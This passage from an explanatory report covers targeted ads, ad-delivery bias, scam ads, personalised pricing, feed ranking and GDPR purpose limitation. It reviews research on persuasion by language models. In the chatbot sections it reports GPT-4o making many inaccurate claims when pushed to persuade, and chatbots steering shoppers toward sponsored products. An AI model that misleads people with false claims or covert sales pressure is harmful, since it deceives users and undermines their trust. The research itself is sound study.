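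A better alternative to limits on collection would be rules on disclosure that ban selling location data, keeping data from lost auctions, and government purchases of data without a warrant. These rules would cover most of the cases and leave a company free to hold long records for its own ads. They would not address theft, court orders or governments that change the rules, and a regulator would have to detect sales that neither party has reason to reveal. The evidence is strongest for reducing the number of companies that hold or can combine someone's data. The evidence for shorter histories and earlier deletion is mostly individual cases, which show that old records can hurt people but not how often.

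## Which harms come from the way ads and prices are targeted?

A platform can harm people through the way it uses their data, even if nobody ever steals, buys or subpoenas its records. A job ad may reach almost no women, a scam may reach the people most likely to fall for it, and a shop may charge more to a customer who has nowhere else to buy. Whether limits on collection would help depends on how much data each harm requires, which is often very little.

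### How a job ad can miss women when the advertiser targets everyone

Suppose a building company bids $2 per click for a job ad and aims it at all adults. The platform predicts that 1.2% of men and 0.8% of women will click, so showing the ad is worth $0.024 for a man and $0.016 for a woman. If the best competing ad is worth $0.02 for every viewer, the platform shows the job ad to every man and no women, although women are only a third less likely to click. In practice, competing ads are worth different amounts for different viewers, so the skew is usually smaller.

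Competition between advertisers can skew who sees an ad even when men and women click equally often. If shops pay more to reach women, a job advertiser with a small budget will lose most of the auctions to reach women, and its ad will be shown mostly to men.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested both effects by buying more than $8,500 of ads on Facebook. Within each experiment they kept the targeting the same and varied one thing, such as the budget or the picture. The share of men among the people who saw their ad fell from over 55% with very low daily budgets to under 45% with high ones. With equal budgets, the audience for a bodybuilding ad was on average more than 75% male, and the audience for a cosmetics ad was more than 90% female.

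The picture accounted for most of the difference in who was shown each ad. The researchers made some pictures 98% transparent, so people saw a white square but software could still read the image. About 60% of the US users shown the stereotypically masculine pictures were men, compared with about 45% for the feminine ones, whether or not the pictures were visible. Viewers can't have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the pictures and predicted who would like them.

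Job ads showed the same pattern. In the most extreme cases, ads with identical targeting reached very different audiences: lumber job ads reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, supermarket cashier ads reached one that was 85% female, and taxi driver ads reached one that was 75% Black. The researchers ran these ads themselves on Facebook several years ago, and they measured who saw the ads but not whether anyone missed out on a job as a result.

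Meta defends its targeting by saying it shows people the ads most relevant to them. If men click more often on ads for building jobs, showing the ads equally to both sexes gets the employer fewer clicks for its money. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Brody (2025) responds with a 1950 Supreme Court ruling on segregated railway dining cars, which held that low average demand from a group doesn't justify refusing service to one of its members. A woman who wants to be a lumberjack is in a similar position if she never sees ads for the job because other women seldom click on them.

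### The housing settlement

In June 2022 Meta settled a US government lawsuit over housing ads. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. It also agreed to stop using a tool that found people similar to a housing advertiser's customers, and to build software called the Variance Reduction System.

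The software compares a group's share of an ad's showings with its share of all the ads that the eligible audience saw in the previous 30 days:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

If women see 50% of all ads shown to a housing ad's eligible audience but only 40% of that ad's showings, the variance is 10%, the share of the ad's showings that would have to move from men to women to close the gap. When the software detects a gap, it raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular viewers.

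The Justice Department and Meta agreed that the variance should be at most 10% for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and for 81% by estimated race. An outside firm would check Meta's reports, and a court would oversee the agreement until 27 June 2026.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the software by running the same ads with and without the housing label that switches it on. They used ads for things like golf and a hair product because Meta may reject housing ads that lack the label. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the software and below 10% in all 18 with it. The variance by sex was below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons even without the software.

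On average, ads reached 9.82% fewer people with the software on, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad, so the disadvantaged group did not benefit from the more equal split.

The targets also have two loopholes. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman produces a variance of zero. Because the targets count ads rather than viewers, Meta could also meet the race target while exempting the largest 19% of ads. In a sample of American political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all showings. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta has exploited either loophole.

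Meta chose to extend the software to job and credit ads, where the settlement sets no targets. Without the software, the audience for the hair product ad was 60% to 65% Black. The share was 43% to 44% when the ad was labeled as a housing ad, and 55% to 60% when it was labeled as a job or credit ad. The voluntary version therefore changed the audience much less, at least for that one ad.

### Lawsuits and rulings since 2025

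Education ads fall outside the settlement. In 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta, alleging that its software steers ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public universities towards white users. That July a judge of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia refused to dismiss the case (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*). At that stage a court decides only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law. Brody, who welcomes the ruling, used to lead the legal team that developed the case.

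In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job ads. The campaign group Global Witness had run ads in several countries. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the viewers of ads for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% of the viewers of ads for jobs such as preschool teacher. The French rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion that October, though neither body's ruling is binding. LexisNexis reports that Meta disagreed and was considering its options.

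### The conflict between bias audits and data minimisation

The Dutch institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds, according to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, a statement by the campaigners' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira. But a company can't check whether Black people see fewer job ads without some idea of which viewers are Black. Because it doesn't need to know anyone's race to show an ad, a strict reading of data minimisation would discourage it from holding the information an audit requires.

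Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. In the EU, the GDPR's special protection for sensitive data covers race but not sex, so it is legally harder to check for racial bias than for sex bias. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, including systems that place targeted job ads. These providers may process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but must delete the data afterwards.

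Outside auditors also need sensitive data. To test for discrimination, Imana and colleagues used North Carolina voter records, which list each voter's race. They uploaded lists of 30,000 voters to Meta, arranged so that a viewer's location revealed the viewer's race. They therefore had to give an advertising company the names of people who hadn't agreed to take part. Few countries publish voter records that would make such a test possible.

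People with little data on record are harder to include in such audits. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that advertised help for new businesses on Google Search. Google labels each viewer as male, female or unknown. In a campaign that maximized clicks, 55.0% of the ads shown to labelled viewers went to men. Splitting the budget equally between ads for men and ads for women reduced this to 52.2%, but excluded everyone labelled unknown. According to earlier research, these people are more likely to be poor or non-binary. Including them raised men's share to 54.7%, but cost less than the strict split. People who avoid Google's profiling can therefore miss ads that an agency targets to correct a bias.

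Still, an audit needs far less data than ad targeting. Meta's software is designed to measure each housing ad's eligible audience with a sample of 6,000 people. A simple random sample of that size estimates a share near 50% to within about 1.3 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. A company could ask a few thousand volunteers for their race, store the answers separately from its advertising records and delete them after the audit. Correcting the skew takes more data, because the software has to adjust bids for individual viewers. Meta's software does this without using anyone's recorded sex or race, but it uses a numerical summary of each viewer.

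### Scam ads

Scammers can use the same targeting tools as legitimate advertisers. *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, Jeff Horwitz's investigation of internal Meta documents for Reuters (November 2025), reported that in late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion. Meta also estimated that it showed users 15 billion high-risk scam ads a day, or more than four for each daily user. The high-risk ads alone earned about $7 billion a year, according to 2LT's *Meta displaying ads for a third of successful scams in U.S* (2025), which works out to roughly $1.28 per thousand showings.

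Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. It charged likely scammers below that threshold more for their ads. If those estimates were accurate, about 90 of every 100 advertisers rated at 90% would be fraudsters who could still advertise. The higher prices may drive out the less profitable scams, but Meta also earns more from each scam ad that remains.

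According to the documents, people who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them. Ars Technica's *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits* (2025) describes this as targeting the users most likely to click. A click on a fake investment ad raises the predicted chance that the person will click on similar ads, so those ads win more of the auctions to show that person an ad. This can happen without anyone at Meta deciding to look for victims.

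Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents "present a selective view" and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, as quoted in a repost of *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*. He also told Reuters that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads. The drop in reports could mean fewer scam ads or fewer people reporting them. The revenue figures don't measure how much users lost.

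At least two lawsuits followed. The Consumer Federation of America accuses Meta of knowingly profiting from scam ads, but Meta says the claim misrepresents its work (Levine, 2026, *Meta Scam Ads Lawsuit*). People who lost money to cryptocurrency scams allege that Meta's tools helped create and target the ads (Levine, 2026, *Meta Crypto Scam Ads Class Action Lawsuit*). As of October 2026, no court had certified the cryptocurrency case as a class action.

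### Who sees risky ads?

Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, recorded the ads that 132 Americans saw on Facebook over three months each in 2021 and 2022. They classified about 32,600 ads and called four types "problematic": deceptive ads, clickbait, ads that seemed to break Facebook's rules, and ads for sensitive products such as loans, gambling or alcohol. These made up 12% of the ads the average participant saw.

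Only 36 participants received 80% of the showings of deceptive ads. The share of ads that were problematic was 5.1 percentage points higher for people born before 1980 than for younger people. It was 6.4 points lower for women than for other participants, mostly because women saw fewer financial ads.

Advertisers set no targeting for 22% of the problematic ads beyond choosing American adults. The researchers still found demographic differences in who saw these ads, so Facebook's software must have contributed. Older people may also have clicked on such ads more often in the past, which would be the feedback loop that the Meta documents described.

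The researchers grouped gambling, alcohol and weight-loss ads in a separate category and found no significant differences in exposure to them by age, sex, race or education. Advertisers did aim these ads more narrowly, at a median audience of 50 million people compared with 118 million for ordinary ads. The study can't show whether people with a gambling problem see more gambling ads, which matters more than their age or sex. To find out, researchers would have to know who has a gambling problem, so they too would need sensitive data.

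### What is known about personalised prices

Companies can also use personal data to choose the price a person sees, which critics call surveillance pricing. In January 2025, FTC staff published early findings (FTC, 2025) from documents supplied by six companies that sell pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey (Today's General Counsel, *FTC Report Examines Surveillance Pricing and Its Impact on Consumers*, 2025). The staff found that sellers can use a person's precise location, browsing history and even mouse movements to set individual prices (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study*).

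The findings don't show how many shops do this, or how much more anyone paid. The staff didn't assess whether any company had broken the law, and their examples were hypothetical, as the law firm BCLP's *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) points out. The FTC announced that its commissioners had voted 3–2 to publish the study. In his dissent, Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman later that month, objected to publishing before the staff had identified clearer effects on prices. The study is therefore good evidence that the tools exist but weak evidence that they cause harm.

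Journalists have documented a few cases of companies charging customers different prices online. In 2012 *The Wall Street Journal* found that the website of Staples, an office supplies chain, usually showed lower prices to people who seemed to live within about 20 miles of a competitor's shop. Areas that got the discounts tended to have higher incomes. In 2015 ProPublica reported that the Princeton Review charged different prices for online tutoring depending on the customer's postcode, and that Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to be offered a higher price. Neither company needed any personal data beyond the customer's location to set prices this way.

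Charging people different prices doesn't always involve personal data. In 2025 *Consumer Reports* and its partners had 437 volunteers check the same groceries on the delivery app Instacart at the same time, and some prices differed by up to 23%. Instacart said it had assigned the prices at random, and soon ended its price tests.

### When do individual prices help poorer buyers?

Individual prices can help poorer people if a single price would be too high for them. Suppose a company sells an online course to 100 potential buyers, and serving each one costs it nothing. The table compares the company's most profitable single price with individual prices set at the most each buyer would pay.

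| What buyers would pay | Single price | Individual prices |
|---|---|---|
| 60 richer people $100, 40 poorer people $40 | $100. Poorer people don't buy | Richer people pay $100, poorer people $40 |
| 30 richer people $100, 70 poorer people $40 | $40. Everyone buys | Richer people pay $100, poorer people $40 |
| 30 poorer people $100, 70 richer people $40 | $40. Everyone buys | Poorer people pay $100, richer people $40 |

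In the top row, individual prices let poorer people take the course, though they pay all that it is worth to them. In the middle row, only richer people are affected, and each pays $60 more. In the bottom row, poorer people will pay more if they have fewer alternatives, for example because they have no car and live far from other shops. This resembles what happened at Staples. Competition can change these results, since sellers may use individual prices to win each other's customers with discounts.

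The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalized prices in an experiment with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website whose customers are businesses. They estimated that personalized prices would raise profits by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers as a group would be worse off, but more than 60% of them would pay less. In their simulations, giving the seller more detailed data sometimes hurt customers and sometimes helped them. Because the customers were businesses, the experiment can't show how poorer households would fare.

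Since November 2025, New York has required most sellers that set individual prices from personal data to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The EU has required a similar disclosure since 2022. A notice may prompt customers to look elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether they are being charged more or less than other people, and it is least useful to those with no other shop nearby.

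### What would a large cut in data change?

Imagine that a platform deleted all its offsite data and every record more than a week old, but went on selling ads by auction.

Ad delivery would probably still be skewed if platforms collected less data. A platform can skew delivery using only a viewer's sex, or something that correlates with it, and a guess about who will like the ad. Sometimes this can happen without any record of the viewer. Corpus and Koenecke cite a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that Google's ad service was more likely to show ads for arrest records next to names common among Black people than next to names common among white people. Removing the sensitive trait doesn't reliably prevent the skew. After a 2019 settlement, Meta built a tool for finding similar audiences that didn't use sex or age, and outside auditors still found biased results.

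Shorter records could make some skew worse. If a woman has spent months reading about forestry, a long history lets the platform predict that she will click on a job ad for lumberjacks. With only a week's history, its prediction will be closer to the average for women, so she is less likely to see the ad. Researchers have not yet measured how often this would happen.

Scam ads would survive too, since many aren't targeted and a single recent click is enough to attract more. But the platform would delete the click after a week, so someone who fell for a scam once would stop attracting extra scam ads sooner. Deleting old records would also make it harder to compile lists of vulnerable people like those that Epsilon sold to fraudsters. Banning advertisers at a lower level of suspicion would probably prevent more fraud without requiring more data about users, but it would also shut out more honest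 businesses.

Without years of someone's purchase records, a seller couldn't use them to set that person's price, but it could still charge by postcode. Reducing the data sellers hold would therefore do more to prevent prices based on purchase history, which may help or hurt poorer buyers, than location-based prices like those at Staples, which were higher in poorer areas.

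## Does knowing more about people give ads and feeds more influence over them?

Critics of targeted advertising also fear that a company with a long record of someone's behaviour might know how to manipulate her into changing her mind. The experiment in which Meta stopped using purchase data to aim ads doesn't settle this, because it changed only who saw the ads. Microtargeting goes further by choosing or writing the message to suit the recipient's traits.

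### Ads matched to personality

In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues published the best-known field test of microtargeting. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* recounts that their Facebook ads reached more than 3.5 million people and were matched to two personality traits, extraversion and openness to experience. A beauty shop's ad for introverts used the slogan "Beauty doesn't have to shout", while its ad for extraverts used a picture and slogan about dancing. Matz and colleagues reported that matched ads brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones.

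The researchers needed very little data about each person they targeted. Facebook didn't offer audiences by personality, so they aimed the ads at people who had liked pages typical of extraverts or introverts. A single like could put someone in the audience, but identifying which pages to use required likes and personality test results from many other people.

Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected that nobody had assigned people to the ads at random. Facebook's software chose who saw each ad by predicting who would click, so the extraverts who saw the extravert ad may have differed from those who saw the other one, and part of the gain may have come from that difference. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. But Ali and colleagues later tested pictures invisible to people and found that a picture alone could change who Facebook showed an ad to,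 which makes the objection hard to dismiss. Purchases were also rare. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million people and sold to 390 of them.

Survey experiments avoid the problem because the researchers decide who reads what. In four such studies, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a small but consistent advantage for political ads that matched the reader's personality. Moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would make about 2,490 more people in every 100,000 rate an ad as persuasive. That could matter in a close election, but people who find an ad persuasive may not change their vote. Telling people about the tailoring doesn't seem to protect them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings in three studies and found that personality-matched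 ads were still more persuasive.

### What does a second trait add?

Tailoring helps only if people respond differently to the same message. Suppose one message moves men's opinions by 6 points on a 100-point scale and women's by 4, and another does the reverse. Either message alone shifts opinion by an average of 5 points in an audience that is half men and half women. Matching the message to the reader's sex raises the average to 6. If the same message works best for both sexes, knowing the reader's sex does not increase the average shift.

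A second trait, such as age, adds something only if older and younger men prefer different messages. The gain also depends on getting the traits right. The data brokers that Neumann and colleagues tested were right about 42% of the people they labelled as men. If a campaign sent the men's message to everyone with that label, the average shift would be:

0.42 × 6 + 0.58 × 4 = 4.84 points

That is less than the 5 points from choosing between the messages at random.

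In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested whether political ads work better when they are matched to more of a person's traits. They showed ads to a sample of Americans, used machine learning to predict which ad would work best on whom, and then tried the predictions on new people. When every ad aimed to change the same opinion, choosing ads this way beat other strategies by an average of 70% or more. However, the advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies they studied, and matching on more than one trait brought no detectable further gain.

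Their method could only choose among existing ads, whereas a language model can write a new message for every reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four political issues for about 8,600 people, using one to nine traits that the readers reported. The tailored messages shifted opinion by 4.83 points on average and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages tailored to the wrong traits shifted it by 3.12 points.

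Each additional trait added an estimated 0.13 points, which Hackenburg and Margetts couldn't distinguish from zero. Even if that estimate is right, going from one trait to nine would add only about one point. They suggest that the best arguments may appeal to most people, or that GPT-4 may represent particular groups' beliefs poorly, relying on stereotypes.

### Chatbots that know whom they are talking to

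Because people can reply to a chatbot, it has more chances to use personal data about them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) paired 900 people with a human or GPT-4 for a ten-minute online debate. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates against a human who lacked them. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the facts than without them.

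That comparison combines the difference between human and machine with the difference between having and lacking the facts. The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, but that result came from a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the facts raised the odds by 49%, with a 95% range from −3% to +128%. So the experiment is consistent with personal data giving a large benefit or none.

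Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran far larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Some models knew the participant's starting opinion and her reasons for holding it. Others also used nine further facts, such as her age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a range from 0.22 to 0.64. That is about a twentieth of the 9.4 points by which the average conversation shifted opinion. Most of the other changes they tried did more:

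| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personalising to the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing to train the model | 1.59 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

Picking among draft replies added only about 0.63 points to commercial models, so it beat personalisation clearly only for open ones.

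The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, and many of these were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A company willing to sacrifice accuracy for persuasion can therefore mislead people without holding any data about them.

Speed also helps language models persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), language models beat 56 elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. The models' replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

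A chatbot that starts without personal data soon gets some, because users explain what they think. In the 2025 experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Part of the difference may come from GPT-4o answering each person's objections. Like contextual advertising, this needs no stored history.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. In the example of the two messages, a matched message beats a mismatched one by 2 points but beats an untailored one by only 1. Studies that compare matched messages with mismatched ones will therefore report larger effects than studies that compare matched messages with untailored ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes earlier research on political chatbots in which personalisation seemed to be the most effective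 strategy in three experiments. A fourth experiment added a group that got untailored answers and found no significant difference.

Small samples also make the evidence harder to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 estimate of 0.43 points has a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way. A similar study with 900 people would have a margin about nine times as wide, roughly 2 points. It would usually miss an effect of 0.43 points, and if it did find one, it would probably overestimate its size.

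Researchers also disagree about which traits are worth using. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that matching a message to people's age or sex won't persuade them unless they see that trait as part of who they are, and that matching it to their personality or moral values should work better. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) report seven small experiments, with 1,788 people in total, in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to a psychological profile had more influence than untailored ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that their own result doesn't rule out effective personalisation.

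If Teeny and Matz are right, the kind of data matters more than the number of facts, so even short records that reveal personality are a reason to worry. The 2025 experiments count against their view. Models that had participants' own reasons for their opinions, which are surely more personal than age or sex, still gained less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also found no clear advantage for microtargeted messages over a single generic one.

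Tailoring can make a chatbot less persuasive if people notice it. Yazan and colleagues gave 407 people an expert's recommendation about an invented flood barrier and then a chatbot that argued against it. One version said it would explain things "based on your background" in, for example, nursing, and used comparisons from that field. It persuaded people less than a neutral version without tailoring. Adding praise and emojis to the neutral version also made it less persuasive, but combining tailoring and friendliness worked better than using either alone. In every group, most people who had first accepted the recommendation changed their minds.

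Wrong guesses about people can also reduce donations. In two experiments with about 650 people each, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*) showed participants charity appeals written either for their own age, sex, politics and religiosity or for someone quite different. Correct tailoring increased donations in one experiment, and incorrect tailoring reduced them in the other. Participants had only 10 cents each to give away, so the results are weak evidence about larger decisions.

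### A chatbot with a memory

These experiments all used short messages or single conversations. A personal assistant might become more influential as it learns more about someone. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot had no memory, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a summary of a questionnaire that took people about 26 minutes.

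People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot with each session. After the first day, people with the two personalised versions were less inclined to take its advice. Stored conversations can't explain this in the memory group, because it had none on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise may have changed how the chatbot behaved.

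Memory may have led people to tell the chatbot more about themselves. Personal disclosures per conversation rose by about 0.25 a day with memory and 0.16 without. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that a service that remembers more may also collect more.

### What the ranking is told to maximise

A feed influences people mainly through what it shows them. A longer history of their activity helps it predict their responses, but whether they benefit depends on which responses raise a post's score.

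Suppose a feed scores each post by multiplying the predicted chance of a reply by 10 and adding the predicted chance of a like. A friend's photo has a 2% chance of a reply and a 60% chance of a like, so it scores 0.80. Using a short history of the user, the system gives a hostile political post a 5% chance of a reply and a 1% chance of a like, for a score of 0.51. A longer history shows that the user often argues with such posts. The predicted chance of a reply rises to 15%, which raises the score to 1.51 and puts the hostile post above the photo.

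If the company also subtracts twice the chance that she would say she doesn't want such posts, which is 80% for the hostile post and 5% for the photo, the scores become −0.09 and 0.70, so the photo ranks higher. The same longer history that worked against her under the first formula now helps her, because the system can also use it to predict what she doesn't want.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* found that X's feed tends to amplify posts that conflict with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. One possible reason is that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the software treats those replies as a sign of interest. The study's data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

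*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets Twitter's ranking put first with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated each tweet without knowing which list it came from.

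The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets normally vary), and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Users wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06, but wanted the ranked political tweets less than the latest political ones, by 0.18.

This comparison can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the feed's objective, because a chronological feed uses no record of behaviour and doesn't maximise anything. Milli and colleagues therefore also re-ranked the same tweets, about 20 per user, by whether the user said she wanted to see more like them. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

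Ranking by what people say they want also takes new personal data, since someone has to ask them. A platform that asked about a few posts and predicted the remaining answers would probably use data on people's behaviour as well. Limiting personal data can therefore conflict with improving the ranking objective.

### Feeds re-ranked in the field

In a 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts hostile to the opposing party up or down in people's feeds on X. Seeing less of this content for ten days made people feel about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale.

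In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 adults either to keep their normal feeds or to use one of five alternatives, such as feeds that promoted constructive posts or added reliable news. The platforms still collected the same kinds of data and chose posts in the same way, but the extension changed what users saw.

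Across the five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues equate this to undoing about two and a half years of the gap's average growth in the United States. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds a day more on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. But users reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being and knowledge of the news didn't change measurably.

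The effect on polarisation only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and it was one of ten main outcomes. With ten independent tests and no real effects, at least one would pass by chance about 40% of the time. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes chance a less likely explanation. The extension did not affect phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so changing the whole platform might have a larger effect.

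A chronological feed doesn't use records of people's behaviour to rank posts, and EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't change detectably.

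For seven weeks, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched some users of X from the chronological feed to the ranked feed and others from ranked to chronological. Switching to the ranked feed made people's views on some issues more conservative, but switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch. So when a company stops using someone's data, she may still follow accounts that its earlier use of the data led her to.

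### Would holding less data reduce influence?

Limiting the length of histories would do little to stop the tailored persuasion that researchers have tested. A campaign could still use age, sex or a single like, and a chatbot could still ask people what they think. Rules about what a system may try to achieve look more promising. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 26.8% of shoppers chose a sponsored product when a chatbot listed such products first. When the chatbot actively promoted them, 55.5% did so, even with a label and a warning.

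Shorter user histories might still make a feed that profits from angry replies less effective at provoking them, because there would be less data on which posts anger each user. They would also make it harder to find people who are easy to sway, which is different from writing them a better message. A rule about what a ranking maximises is as hard for outsiders to check as other rules on how data is used.

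The case against limiting how much data is collected has a large gap, because none of the persuasion experiments varied the length of a real behavioural history to test whether a longer one made people easier to persuade. The experiments gave the persuader up to nine traits, a questionnaire or a few days of conversation, whereas Meta's ad model can draw on thousands of a person's actions. A very detailed record might show when someone is vulnerable, such as soon after a bereavement, which a list of traits would miss.

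Changes in opinion may also be a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which chatbots raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The size of a chatbot's effect on attitudes didn't predict its effect on behaviour. Personal data could therefore affect purchases and votes more or less than the opinion surveys suggest.

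The long-run effects are mostly unknown. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the shift produced by GPT-4o remained after a month, but a feed can influence people every day for years. Milli and colleagues and Stray and colleagues studied only adults, so their results can't establish whether feeds that learn from teenagers' records influence them more strongly. People who post for a living also learn which posts rank well, and they would probably write different ones if a platform changed its formula for everyone. An experiment on a few thousand users can't measure that effect.

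## What do purpose limitation and data minimisation require of targeted advertising?

European law has long had general rules on both the use and the volume of personal data. The current rules are in Article 5 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Purpose limitation requires companies to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later processing that is incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes. Storage limitation forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purposes require. In 2025, the European Commission proposed amending parts of the GDPR in a package known as the Digital Omnibus.

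### Why the wording of the purpose matters

Purpose limitation governs use. A company with an enormous archive can comply with it by doing only what it announced when it collected the data, or something compatible. Minimisation governs volume, so a company can break it by gathering too much, even if it never does anything objectionable with the surplus. But both rules refer back to the stated purpose, and its wording decides how much they restrict. A weather app could describe its purpose in several ways:

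| Stated purpose | Location data the purpose needs | Does selling locations to advertisers fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Show the forecast for where the user is | One rough position, deleted once the forecast loads | No |
| Warn of rain on the user's usual routes | A few weeks of positions | No |
| Show ads for nearby shops in the app | A fairly precise position while the app is open | Not obviously, since the app can choose the ads itself |
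| Personalise the user's experience | No clear limit | Arguably |

A weather forecast needs only a rough location. One degree of latitude is about 111 km, so coordinates rounded to two decimal places locate a phone to within about a kilometre. Five decimal places locate it to within about a metre, which is close enough to pick out a house.

Data minimisation limits two of the five dimensions of volume, the kinds of data a company holds and how far back the data goes. Storage limitation limits how long the data is kept. Purpose limitation limits how many companies hold it, because passing data to another company is a further use that must be compatible with the purpose it was collected for. None of these principles caps how many people a company holds data on.

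The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), written by the EU's national data protection authorities about an earlier law with the same wording, warns that "marketing purposes" and "improving users' experience" will usually be too vague without more detail. A company that states its purpose badly is still bound by purpose limitation, and regulators work out the real purpose from the facts and from what customers could reasonably expect. The purpose must also be lawful in a broad sense. In one example, a shop with a vague notice about "marketing" gives better discounts to customers with Asian surnames. This would be unlawful discrimination even if the shop announced it clearly.

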